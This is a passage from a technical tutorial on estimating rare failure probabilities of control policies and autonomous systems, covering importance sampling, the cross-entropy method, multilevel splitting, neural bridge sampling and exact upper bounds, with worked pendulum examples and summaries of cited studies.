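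Adding one more push to the two-step pendulum from the first section makes it a three-step chain. At each step the pendulum is pushed left with probability 0.1, pushed right with probability 0.1, and not pushed with probability 0.8. Its lean is the difference between the number of left and right pushes so far. The pendulum falls, ending the rollout, as soon as the lean reaches two in either direction.

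We can compute V by working backwards. With one push left, a pendulum leaning one to the right falls only if the push is to the right, so V = 0.1, and an upright pendulum can no longer fall, so V = 0. With two pushes left, a lean of one gives V = 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.18, and an upright pendulum has V = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02. At the start, V = 0.1 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.052, which is μ. The formula then gives the ideal proposal:

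| Pushes left | Lean | V | Left | None | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | upright | 0.052 | 0.346 | 0.308 | 0.346 |
| 2 | upright | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | one to the right | 0.18 | 0 | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| 1 | one to the right | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sequence right, none, right has nominal probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.008. Under the proposal it has probability 0.346 × 0.444 × 1 = 0.154, so its weight is 0.052, which equals the probability of a violation. The first push is equally likely to go left or right, and later pushes go in the same direction, so a single state-dependent rule covers both failure modes.

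One rollout from this proposal gives μ exactly, whereas plain Monte Carlo needs 1,823 rollouts for a 10% relative error. The best symmetric proposal that does not depend on the lean pushes each way with probability about 0.35 and needs 218 rollouts for the same error.

Physicists and chemists call V the committor function. In *Adaptive Importance Sampling Based on Fault Tree Analysis*, Chennetier, Chraibi and colleagues define it as the probability that the rare event will occur given the current state, and use it to find failures of industrial systems whose components break and get repaired at random times. Their version of the rule sets the rates of these breakdowns and repairs. If the system is k times as likely to fail when a component's status changes now as when it doesn't, the ideal simulation multiplies the rate of that change by k.

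V at the start state is μ, so a tester who knew V exactly would not need to simulate. An approximate V is still useful because the weights correct for the proposal it produces. If the tester of the three-step pendulum ignored time and used the values for two pushes remaining at every step, the estimate would still be unbiased and would need about 119 rollouts. Setting V to zero where its true value is positive is the dangerous error. If the tester did this for every state in which the pendulum leans left, the estimate would converge to 0.026, half the true value.

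Working backwards through a table becomes impossible for large systems. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer describe each car at a road junction by 900 possible states. Two cars have 810,000 joint states, which a computer can handle, but five have about 6 × 10¹⁴. They therefore solve the problem for the tested car and one other car at a time, and train a small network to combine the answers.

Chennetier and colleagues replace the table with a formula with a few adjustable parameters. The formula only has to be proportional to V, since the proposal depends on ratios. In their main example, a cooling pool for spent nuclear fuel, the simplest formula rises with the number of broken components. They warn that the simulation may then break the wrong components if the parameters are small, or too many if they are large, which produces implausible trajectories with very low weights. A better formula measures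 how close the pool is to completing any of its 69 minimal cut sets, the smallest groups of components whose joint failure stops the system from working.

### Randomness outside the tester's control

The probabilities of random transitions cancel from the importance weight, but the transitions still make the outcome vary. Corso, Kim and their co-authors cite earlier work showing that the variance of a sequential estimate rises as the controlled variables have less influence over what happens next. In the limiting case, the tester can choose only the start state. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues derived the best proposal for this case in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018).

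Let x be the start state, p(x) its nominal probability and f(x) the probability that a rollout from x contains a violation. The weight is p(x)/q(x), and a rollout from x contributes its weight with probability f(x), so the mean square of a rollout's contribution is

$$\int q(x)\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)^2 f(x)\,dx=\int\frac{p(x)^2f(x)}{q(x)}\,dx$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a lower bound on this integral:

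$$\left(\int p\sqrt f\,dx\right)^2=\left(\int\frac{p\sqrt f}{\sqrt q}\,\sqrt q\,dx\right)^2\le\int\frac{p^2f}{q}\,dx\cdot\int q\,dx$$

The last integral is 1. The two sides are equal when the two factors in the middle are proportional, which requires

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

The square root has a parallel in survey sampling, where a statistician estimating a total over several groups samples each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation within it. A violation that happens with probability f has standard deviation √(f(1 − f)), which is nearly √f when f is small. If f is always 0 or 1, √f = f and the rule gives the zero-variance proposal again.

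Choosing start states in proportion to p(x)f(x), the share of real violations that begin there, gives no improvement over plain Monte Carlo when every start state has some chance of a violation. Substituting this proposal into the integral gives a mean square of exactly μ, the same as for plain Monte Carlo.

The three-step pendulum shows why. If we treat the position after the first push as the start state and leave the other two pushes to chance, 31% of violations start from the upright position, so the proportional rule starts 31% of rollouts there. But only one upright start in 50 leads to a fall, and each fall has weight 0.8/0.308 = 2.6, so a few falls with large weights dominate the estimate. The square-root rule starts 57% of rollouts upright.

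With the best proposal in each case, the cost depends on how many pushes the tester controls:

| Pushes under control | Rollouts for 10% error |
|---|---|
| All three | 1 |
| First two | 443 |
| First only | 1,350 |
| None | 1,823 |

Losing control of just the last push was worse than ignoring the lean. A tester with limited programming time may therefore gain more from connecting another source of randomness to the adversary than from refining the proposal.

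To use the square-root rule, Uesato and colleagues draw a start state from the nominal distribution, keep it with probability √f(x), and otherwise draw again. They assume that evaluating f takes almost no compute compared with a rollout. The true f is unknown, so they use a prediction learned from weaker versions of the same policy and let the exponent vary. They suggest that an exponent above one half may work better if the prediction is too high, and an exponent below one half if it is too low.

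### The cross-entropy method

Without V or f, a tester can start from the nominal distribution and improve the proposal from its own rollouts. The cross-entropy method does this for a family of proposals q_θ, where θ stands for adjustable numbers such as the mean of each push. It needs a severity score, a number saying how close each rollout came to a violation. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, set out the steps:

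1. Sample N rollouts from the current proposal, beginning with the nominal distribution.
2. Rank them by severity and keep the worst fraction ρ, typically between 1% and 10%.
3. Take the lowest score among those kept as a temporary threshold. If it lies beyond the real limit, use the real limit.
4. Refit the proposal to the rollouts at or beyond the threshold, using their importance weights.
5. Repeat until the threshold reaches the real limit, then draw a fresh and usually larger sample and compute the estimate.

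The refitting in step 4 is a weighted maximum-likelihood fit. It finds the θ under which the retained rollouts would have been most probable, counting each according to its weight:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\arg\max_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{\text{score}_i\ge\gamma_k\}\;w(\tau_i)\,\log q_\theta(\tau_i)$$

where γ_k is the threshold in round k.

Take the earlier system with 100 standard normal pushes and a violation when their sum exceeds 40. Let the severity be the sum, let θ be one shift shared by all the pushes, and keep the worst 10%. With samples large enough for noise not to matter, the method needs three rounds:

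| Round | Mean of the sum when sampling | Threshold | Mean after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12.8 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 30.4 | 33.2 |
| 3 | 33.2 | 40 | 42.3 |

With the final shift of 0.423, the tester needs about 450 rollouts for a 10% error, compared with 447 for the best possible shift. If the tester had started with the real limit and run 1,000 nominal rollouts, there would have been a 97% chance of seeing no violations to fit a shift to.

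The weights in step 4 correct for sampling from the current proposal, so that the fit describes violations as they occur in operation. Without them, the mean of the rollouts above 40 would always exceed the mean of the proposal that produced them, and each round would push the proposal further past the limit. The table in the previous section shows that overshooting can be worse than not using importance sampling at all.

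Kroese and colleagues test the method on a project of ten activities with random durations, each averaging one unit of time. They estimate the probability that the longest chain of dependent activities takes at least 20 units. The thresholds rose from 7.05 to 11.09, 14.69, 17.87 and finally 20. A final million samples then gave an estimate of 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ with an estimated relative error of 2%, while a million plain samples typically gave 3 × 10⁻⁶ with an error of 60%. The method had at least doubled the average duration of most activities. It left one activity nearly unchanged, and that activity lies only on a chain of two that rarely determines the total time.

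They also give an example where the method goes wrong. It has 80 independent yes-or-no variables, each "yes" with probability 0.1, and the event is that at least 48 are "yes". The true probability is about 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. Five rounds of 10,000 samples produced a proposal whose typical estimate was 3 × 10⁻²⁸, with a reported relative error of 30%. The true probability is more than five reported standard errors above that estimate.

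The cause was noise in fitting 80 separate parameters from unevenly weighted samples. Fitting the same kind of proposal to draws from the zero-variance distribution itself gave a typical estimate of 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸ with an error of 1%. Those draws came from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way of sampling from a distribution known only up to a constant factor. A larger sample in each round also helps.

The logarithm of a trajectory's probability under a policy is a sum with one term per step, so the tester can fit a single rule q_θ(a | s), such as a neural network, to all the steps together, without separate parameters for each step. PG-AIS and SPAIS, two algorithms tested on small control systems, fit their proposals this way.

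### What the severity score has to provide

For collision avoidance, the usual score is the miss distance, the smallest gap between the vehicles. For more complicated rules, Corso, Moss and their co-authors describe robustness, which is computed from a formal statement of the rule and measures by how much a trajectory kept or broke it. One of their rules forbids two aircraft from being within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. They caution that robustness can change abruptly and that the variable with the largest numerical range can dominate it.

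The cross-entropy method stalls if the only signal is whether a violation occurred. All safe rollouts then have the same score, so there is no intermediate threshold and ranking them doesn't show how to improve the proposal. Uesato and colleagues had a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes after training on 300,000. They judged that the cross-entropy method would need considerably more than 300,000 episodes to fit a good proposal, so they learned from weaker agents instead.

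Markov chain methods have a similar problem. The probability of moving from one trajectory to another depends on the ratio of their weights, and safe trajectories have weight zero under the zero-variance distribution, so the chain rejects most proposed moves. Delecki and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test for a violation with a smooth curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 as the score crosses the limit, which gives near misses some weight during fitting. Their final estimate still uses the real limit.

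### Covering every failure mode

Step 4 of the cross-entropy method estimates the proposal that minimises D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. D, called the forward divergence, averages log(q*/q) over violations as they occur in operation. The reverse divergence averages log(q/q*) over rollouts from the proposal. The two divergences penalise different errors in the fitted proposal.

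For the two-sided limit at 40 and −40, one imperfect proposal might reproduce the violations above 40 perfectly but never produce any below −40. Its reverse divergence is only log 2, or 0.69, but its forward divergence is infinite because it gives half the real violations zero probability. A second proposal might reproduce the violations on both sides but waste half its rollouts on safe trajectories. Its forward divergence is log 2 and its reverse divergence is infinite. The second proposal is clearly better for estimating μ, because it needs 100 rollouts for a 10% error, while the first converges to half the true value. Fitting by forward divergence therefore favours proposals that cover all the failure modes, and Delecki and colleagues choose it for that reason.

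This preference doesn't guarantee coverage. The family of proposals also has to be flexible enough, and a single shift shared by all pushes is not. When half the violations are on each side, the pushes in violating rollouts average zero, so forward divergence is smallest at a shift of zero, which is plain Monte Carlo. A proposal that can widen the distribution of the sum does better. The best fit gives the sum a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 42.3, and 34% of rollouts then violate the limit. This proposal needs about 1,750 rollouts, roughly four times as many as the mixture of two shifts, because it spreads them from far below −40 to far above 40, while real violations cluster just past the limits.

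The other weakness is that the tester has to estimate D, an average over real violations, from rollouts of the current proposal. If none of these rollouts falls below −40, the estimate contains no penalty for missing that side. The severity score can cause this omission in the first round. For example, ranking rollouts by the sum instead of its absolute value would discard every rollout heading towards −40.

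### Several proposals at once

When one proposal can't represent every failure mode, a tester can use several, each concentrating on a different mode. This is multiple importance sampling. Suppose M proposals each supply the same number of rollouts. The obvious weight divides p by the probability under the proposal that actually produced the rollout. The deterministic-mixture weight divides by the average over all M proposals instead:

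$$w_{\mathrm{DM}}(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau)}{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}q^{(m)}(\tau)}$$

In the two-step pendulum, two pushes in the same direction cause a fall, and μ = 0.02. One proposal pushes right with probability 0.8, left with 0.1 and not at all with 0.1, and the other is its mirror image. The right-pushing proposal produces two right pushes with probability 0.64 and two left pushes with probability 0.01. With the obvious weight, a fall to the right counts 0.01/0.64 = 0.0156 if it came from the right-pushing proposal, but 0.01/0.01 = 1, or 64 times as much, if the same fall came from the left-pushing one. Falls with weight 1 make up about one rollout in 100 and produce nearly all the variance.

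Deterministic-mixture weighting gives every fall a weight of 0.01/((0.64 + 0.01)/2) = 0.0308, whichever proposal it came from. Reaching a 10% relative error now takes 54 rollouts instead of 2,439. Corso, Kim and their co-authors note that this weighting has provably lower variance in general. The weighting takes more computation, because every rollout needs its probability under every proposal.

To fit several proposals, the tester assigns each sampled trajectory to the proposal that gives it the highest probability, refits each proposal to its own group, and repeats. The proposals can then specialise in different modes, but only modes that appear in the samples. The tester must also choose the number of proposals, M, in advance.

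Including the nominal distribution p among the M proposals limits the variance. The average in the denominator is then at least p/M, so no weight can exceed M and the mean square cannot exceed Mμ. With two proposals, the variance is at most about twice that of plain Monte Carlo. This protects against the huge hidden variances described in the previous section, but a mode that only the nominal distribution reaches will still appear as rarely as it does in plain Monte Carlo.

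### From exponential tilting to reinforcement learning

Importance sampling goes back to Kahn and Harris in 1951, according to Chennetier and colleagues. The classical way to build a proposal for a rare event is exponential tilting, which multiplies the nominal density of each input x by exp(θx) and rescales it. For a standard normal push, this shifts the mean by θ, so the shifts in the previous section were all exponential tilts. Choosing θ with large-deviations theory requires a formula for how the inputs lead to the event, which a tester of a black-box policy doesn't have.

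As Kroese and colleagues recount, Reuven Rubinstein's 1997 paper replaced the formula with samples, choosing the proposal's parameters by minimising an estimate of the variance. That is usually a hard optimisation problem, so papers in 1999 and 2001 minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. For tilted distributions, the new problem has an explicit solution, in which the fitted mean is the weighted average of the violating samples. In the one-sided example above, the switch loses almost no accuracy.

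Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*. They wanted to estimate the long-run reward of a policy that rare events can disrupt, such as a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. An earlier algorithm by Ahamed, Borkar and Juneja had moved a simulated process towards the zero-variance distribution, but it assumed that the tester knew and could change every transition probability. Frank and colleagues let the tester change only how often the rare event happens in each state. They acknowledge that this one control generally can't achieve zero variance.

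The best rate at which to simulate the rare event in a given state equals the share of that state's value that comes from the event. If gusts have probability 0.001 per step, and 40% of the future violations from some state begin with a gust at the next step, the simulator should produce a gust there with probability 0.4. A step with a gust then has weight 0.001/0.4 = 0.0025. The shares are unknown at first, so the algorithm starts with a rate of one half in every state, updates it from experience, and keeps it strictly between 0 and 1.

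This is the same proportional rule, without a square root, that gained nothing in the three-step example, but here the algorithm averages something different. It uses temporal-difference learning, which updates the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next instead of waiting for the rollout to end, so later randomness adds much less noise to each update.

In 2010, Chryssanthacopoulos, Kochenderfer and Williams extended importance sampling to whole sequences of decisions, using dynamic programming to estimate the probability of aircraft conflicts. Delecki and colleagues note that this method works only for small, discrete state spaces. The neural-network proposals in PG-AIS, VB-AIS and SPAIS are meant to remove that restriction.

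## Theory and tests: reaching a rare violation through intermediate levels

Importance sampling makes violations commoner by changing the disturbances. Splitting leaves the disturbances at their nominal probabilities and copies the rollouts that come closest to a violation. A pendulum that ends up leaning 45 degrees usually passes through smaller leans on the way, so a tester can measure how often it gets from one lean to the next. If one rollout in ten reaches the first of six levels, and one in ten of those at each level goes on to the next, the chance of passing all six is 0.1⁶, or 10⁻⁶. For K levels, the last of which is the violation itself,

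$$\mu=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_k,\qquad p_k=P(\text{reach level }k\mid\text{reached level }k-1)$$

### Splitting at fixed levels

The tester runs M rollouts until each one reaches the first level or ends. When a rollout reaches the level, the tester saves its state. The next M rollouts start from randomly chosen saved states and continue with fresh disturbances until they reach the second level or end, and so on. The estimate is the product of the fractions of rollouts that reached each level.

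In the three-step pendulum, which falls when its lean reaches two, a lean of one can serve as the intermediate level. Of the initial rollouts, 48.8% reach it, and 10.7% of the rollouts restarted from there fall. Multiplying 0.488 by 0.107 gives the correct μ of 0.052. About a quarter of the saved states have no pushes left, so rollouts restarted from them cannot fall and are wasted. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) addresses this problem by automatically deriving a score that accounts for time, but its method needs a formal model of the system, which a tester of a black-box policy doesn't have.

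Each stage is plain Monte Carlo for a fairly common event, so its relative variance is (1 − p_k)/(p_k M). López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, add these up to approximate the total:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2}\approx\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1-p_k}{p_kM}$$

The approximation ignores the dependence between rollouts that share a history. With six levels, each reached from the previous one with probability 0.1, the sum is 54/M, so a 10% relative error requires 5,400 rollouts per level, or 32,400 in all. Plain Monte Carlo requires 100 million rollouts for the same relative error, all run from the beginning.

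The saving depends on where the levels lie. If one of the six stages had probability 0.001 and the other five had equal probabilities, with the overall probability unchanged, the variance would be about 19 times as large as with six equal stages. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) also notes that efficiency depends strongly on the thresholds. The number of copies matters too. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) describes a 1999 analysis by Glasserman and others that suggests keeping the expected number of rollouts stable. If one rollout in ten passes each level, making ten copies of each survivor keeps the number stable. Over six levels, twenty copies would multiply the expected number by 64, and five would divide it by 64.

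### Choosing the levels during the run

Adaptive multilevel splitting finds the levels from the rollouts themselves. Like the cross-entropy method, it needs a severity score. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, describe a version for time-stepped simulations:

1. Run n rollouts from the nominal distribution and record the highest score each one reaches.
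2. Rank these peaks and take the k-th lowest as the current level.
3. Discard every rollout whose peak does not exceed the level, including any ties.
4. Replace each discarded rollout with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, up to the moment when the survivor first exceeded the level. Continue the copy with fresh disturbances.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level passes the limit. Multiply together the surviving fractions from all the rounds, then multiply by the fraction of final rollouts that contain a violation.

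With n = 100 and k = 1, each round without ties multiplies the estimate by 0.99, so reaching 10⁻⁶ takes about 1,380 rounds. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) gives subset simulation as another name for the method. Engineers often use that name for a version that changes the disturbances of surviving rollouts instead of restarting them partway.

Bréhier and his co-authors proved that the estimate is unbiased for any number of rollouts, any k and any choice of score, as long as the program handles ties correctly. Ties are common in time-stepped simulations because two copies that never rise above their shared branching point have the same peak. In one test, the true probability was 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, but a faulty version that replaced exactly one rollout each round, even when several were tied, gave an average of 1.4 × 10⁻¹², almost 100 times too low. This happened because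 the level sometimes failed to rise, and each extra round still multiplied the estimate by a factor below one.

### Cost in the ideal case

Unbiasedness says nothing about the spread of the estimates. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, calculated it on the assumption that each replacement is an independent draw from the nominal distribution of rollouts above the current level. For rollouts, this essentially requires V(s), the probability of a violation from the current state, as the score. With k = 1, the number of rounds then follows a Poisson distribution with mean n ln(1/μ), and

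$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2}=\mu^{-1/n}-1\approx\frac{\ln(1/\mu)}{n}$$

A relative error of ε therefore requires n ≈ ln(1/μ)/ε² initial rollouts. The algorithm also simulates about n ln(1/μ) replacements, for a total of roughly [ln(1/μ) + (ln(1/μ))²]/ε².

| μ | Plain Monte Carlo, 10% error | Ideal adaptive splitting, 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 99,900 | 5,500 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 million | 20,500 |
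| 10⁻⁹ | 100 billion | 45,000 |

Making the event a million times rarer multiplies the computation splitting needs by only about eight. In practice the score is never exactly V, so these figures are a best case.

Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2015), in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting*, proved that the ideal estimate is approximately normal when n is large, which justifies the usual error bars. With few rollouts, the estimate is skewed. For n = 20 and μ = 10⁻⁹, its median is about 60% of the true value, even with a perfect score.

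### Restarting or mutating rollouts

To branch a rollout, the tester must be able to save everything in the simulation that affects the future and continue from that point several times with independent randomness. This includes any memory the policy has, such as the internal state of a recurrent neural network. Copying is useless if only the start state is random, because every copy then has the same future.

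When branching is impossible, the tester can treat the list of disturbances as one vector. A Markov chain makes small random changes to a surviving vector, reruns the simulation from the start, and rejects changes that lower the score below the level. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset note that this introduces bias and correlation between rollouts, which disappear only as the number of changes per round grows. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing in industry, recommends this form of subset simulation for rare but realistic traffic situations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a version that steers the changes with gradients.

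### How a misleading score hides a failure mode

Every violation has to score above the final level. As in the cross-entropy method, a score that tracks only one side of a two-sided limit misses violations on the other side.

A score can include every failure mode and still favour one of them far too strongly. In their paper on unbiasedness, Bréhier and colleagues simulated a particle that starts beside one of two valleys and very rarely crosses to the other. It can cross by an upper route through a shallow hollow or a lower route over a pass. They scored its progress either by distance from the starting valley or by horizontal position, using 100 rollouts in each run of the algorithm.

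At one temperature, four million runs with the distance score gave a crossing probability of 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 70% of it from the upper route. Among runs that found any crossing, about half found only the upper route and most of the rest only the lower one. With the horizontal score, 98% found only the lower route and 0.05% found only the upper one. Estimates from the lower-route runs averaged 9.7 × 10⁻¹¹, less than a third of the true value. Those from the rare upper-route runs averaged 10⁻⁶, about 10,000 times as much, so the overall average can still be correct.

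Researchers call this apparent bias. A tester who makes a few dozen runs will probably see consistent estimates, a small error bar and a single failure mode. At a lower temperature, leaving out the largest 100 of six million estimates reduced the average for the horizontal score from 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹ to 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

The paper recommends repeating the calculation with several scores and adding runs until the confidence intervals overlap. All the scores give unbiased estimates, so a clear disagreement means there are too few runs. At the lowest temperature tested, the estimates from the three scores still disagreed after six million runs. Agreement is weaker evidence that there are enough runs, because runs using different scores can all undersample the same route.

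### Neural bridge sampling

Hard levels are awkward when the violating region is thin or oddly shaped, since most small changes to a surviving rollout take it back below the level. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the levels with a gradual penalty. Let x be the list of simulation parameters, such as gusts of wind, and let m(x) be the margin by which the rollout stays within the limit, or zero if it violates it. The chain of intermediate distributions is

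$$\rho_k(x)=p(x)\,e^{-\beta_k m(x)},\qquad 0=\beta_0<\beta_1<\dots<\beta_K$$

At β = 0 this is the nominal distribution. As β grows, safe rollouts become less and less probable, while violating ones keep their nominal density. Let Z_k be the total mass of ρ_k, so that Z_0 = 1. The violation probability is then

$$\mu=\left(\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}}\right)\times P_K(\text{violation})$$

where P_K is ρ_K rescaled to sum to one. The ratios have the same role as the conditional probabilities in splitting.

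At each stage, the algorithm chooses the largest β that keeps the next ratio above a preset fraction. It then resamples the current rollouts in proportion to ρ_k/ρ_{k−1}, which copies the more dangerous ones, and moves the copies with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This Markov chain method uses gradients to propose long moves that have a good chance of acceptance. The gradient of the margin shows which changes to the parameters bring a violation closer. The algorithm stops once a preset share of the rollouts violate the limit.

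To estimate each ratio, the method compares both neighbouring distributions with a bridge between them, the geometric mean √(ρ_{k−1}ρ_k):

$$\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}}=\frac{\mathbb E_{P_{k-1}}\big[\sqrt{\rho_k/\rho_{k-1}}\big]}{\mathbb E_{P_k}\big[\sqrt{\rho_{k-1}/\rho_k}\big]}$$

The numerator is the bridge's total mass divided by Z_{k−1}, and the denominator is the same mass divided by Z_k, so the bridge cancels and leaves Z_k/Z_{k−1}. The error depends on the overlap between neighbouring distributions, G = ∫√(P_{k−1}P_k), which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are disjoint. If 1/G² is at most D for every pair of neighbours, the relative mean-square error with N rollouts per stage is at most 2KD/N. This bound assumes that N is large and that the Markov chains have run long enough to explore each distribution.

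More stages would increase the overlap but take more simulations. Sinha and his co-authors instead train a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network, to map the rollouts at each stage onto a standard Gaussian. The mapping makes neighbouring distributions nearly alike and helps the Markov chain move more easily. Because it is invertible, it leaves the Z_k unchanged. Training the flow needs no simulations, but computing the mapped ratios takes 2KN extra simulations, compared with N(1 + KT) for the rest of the algorithm, where T is the number of moves per stage.

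They compared the full method with plain Monte Carlo, adaptive multilevel splitting and a bridge method without the flow. Each had the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator runs and ten trials. The table converts their mean-square errors into percentages of the true rate:

| Test problem | True rate | Plain | Splitting | Bridge, no flow | Neural bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional example | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
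| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

In MountainCar, a neural-network controller has to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. Earlier work had formally verified that the controller reaches the required reward from every start position in a given range if the car starts at rest. When Sinha and his co-authors added a tiny random starting speed, the controller failed about once in 60,000 runs. The failures lie in a thin, sharply curved region of start states, which splitting explored so poorly that it did worse than counting failures in ordinary runs.

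The rockets had to land within 15 metres of a pad's centre despite gusts described by 100 numbers. The true failure rates for the rockets and for MountainCar came from 50 million plain rollouts. Neural bridge sampling showed with confidence that Rocket 1 failed more often than the target rate of 10⁻⁵, but plain Monte Carlo could not show this with the same budget.

The two racing policies steer from camera images and have almost identical average rewards, 903 and 899, but AttentionAgentRacer fails, with a reward of 150 or less, about two and a half times as often. Each simulation took up to a minute, so the reference rates come from only two million rollouts, which produced roughly 50 and 19 failures. Those rates are uncertain, so the errors in the table for these policies measure only the scatter between trials. The simulator could not supply gradients, so the testers fitted a statistical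 approximation to obtain them.

Neural bridge sampling had the lowest error in all six tests. Part of its advantage over splitting comes from gradients, which splitting does not use. Ten trials are also too few to rule out a rare large estimate like those in the two-route example.

### Collisions between cars with imperfect awareness

*Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) applies fixed-level splitting to a lane change on a three-lane road. Two self-driving cars, one in each outer lane, move into the same gap in the middle lane. Only one car can notice the other, and only at close enough range. After a random reaction delay, that car estimates the time to collision and returns to its original lane if the estimate is ten seconds or less.

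The levels are six nested ellipses around each car. A rollout passes a level when the matching ellipses of the two cars touch. The innermost ellipse fits tightly around the car, so contact between the innermost pair counts as a collision. The outermost ellipse is twice that size. The algorithm copies the rollouts that pass a level as evenly as possible. If 30 of 100 pass, each of the 30 gets three copies, and ten of them, chosen at random, get a fourth. This avoids the extra noise of choosing every copy at random.

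The team averaged 100 repetitions with 100 rollouts per level, and varied the size of the zone in which the aware car notices the other:

| Relative size of awareness zone | Splitting | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5825 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.6275 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.6725 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.7 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.7375 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |

Enlarging the zone by about 10% cut the estimated collision probability by a factor of about 350. The two methods agree where both recorded collisions, but nothing independently confirms the three lowest rates. The nonzero plain Monte Carlo estimates are exact multiples of one in a million, which suggests a million rollouts. If the tester used that many for every zone size and the true rate were 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, as splitting estimated for one zone, the chance of seeing no collisions there would be only about 1 in 2,000. That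 splitting estimate may therefore be too high.

Intermediate targets can also help a search that doesn't estimate a rate. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first search for hazardous encounters between vehicles, then mutate those scenarios until they produce collisions. In tests of Baidu's Apollo driving system, they found up to 12 types of collision in one run, twice as many as earlier methods did.

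### Choosing between splitting and importance sampling

Splitting suits violations that develop gradually in a simulator with many sources of randomness. The tester only has to sample the disturbances, not know their probabilities or control them individually. Splitting also avoids the product of likelihood ratios that can ruin importance sampling over long horizons. Zaker and colleagues chose splitting partly because those ratios become unreliable in high dimensions.

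The simulator can itself be learned. López and Azarbahram trained a diffusion model, which generates samples by removing noise in steps, to continue a wireless network's history from any saved state. They then ran splitting on the model. This estimates the failure rate of the learned model, so errors in how it reproduces the approach to failure carry over into the estimate.

Importance sampling works better than splitting when a violation comes without warning. Suppose a car crashes only if a sensor cuts out, which happens in one rollout in a million, and nothing beforehand raises the score. Splitting has no intermediate level to use, so it does no better than plain Monte Carlo. With a proposal that makes the sensor cut out in half the rollouts, importance sampling needs only 100 rollouts for a 10% relative error.

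Importance sampling also needs fewer rollouts than splitting when the tester already knows a good proposal. For the sum of 100 pushes with a limit at 40, importance sampling with the shift of 0.4 needed 451 rollouts, while even ideal splitting would need about 11,800. If the limit also applies at −40, the same shift gives an estimate of half the true rate, but splitting on the absolute value of the sum can cover both sides without a separate proposal for each.

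A tester can also combine the two methods. Sinha and colleagues point out that the flows they train during bridge sampling can later be used as importance-sampling proposals.

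## Theory: bounds that hold for a finite number of rollouts

The methods so far give estimates, but a safety case often needs a guaranteed upper limit on μ, meaning one that is too low in at most, say, 5% of experiments with the number of rollouts actually run. Counting violations gives such a limit directly, and weighted rollouts can give one too, but only with drawbacks.

### Exact limits from counting

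Suppose a tester runs 50,000 pendulum rollouts and sees two falls, so the estimate is 4 × 10⁻⁵. To find an upper limit, the tester works out for each candidate value of μ how likely two or fewer falls would be. At μ = 1.26 × 10⁻⁴, which predicts 6.3 falls on average, the chance is 5%, and it is smaller for any higher μ. The 95% upper limit is therefore 1.26 × 10⁻⁴, about five times the pendulum's true rate. For k violations in N rollouts and an error level β, the limit is

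$$\mu_{\max}=\max\Big\{e:\ \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom Nj e^{j}(1-e)^{N-j}\ \ge\ \beta\Big\}$$

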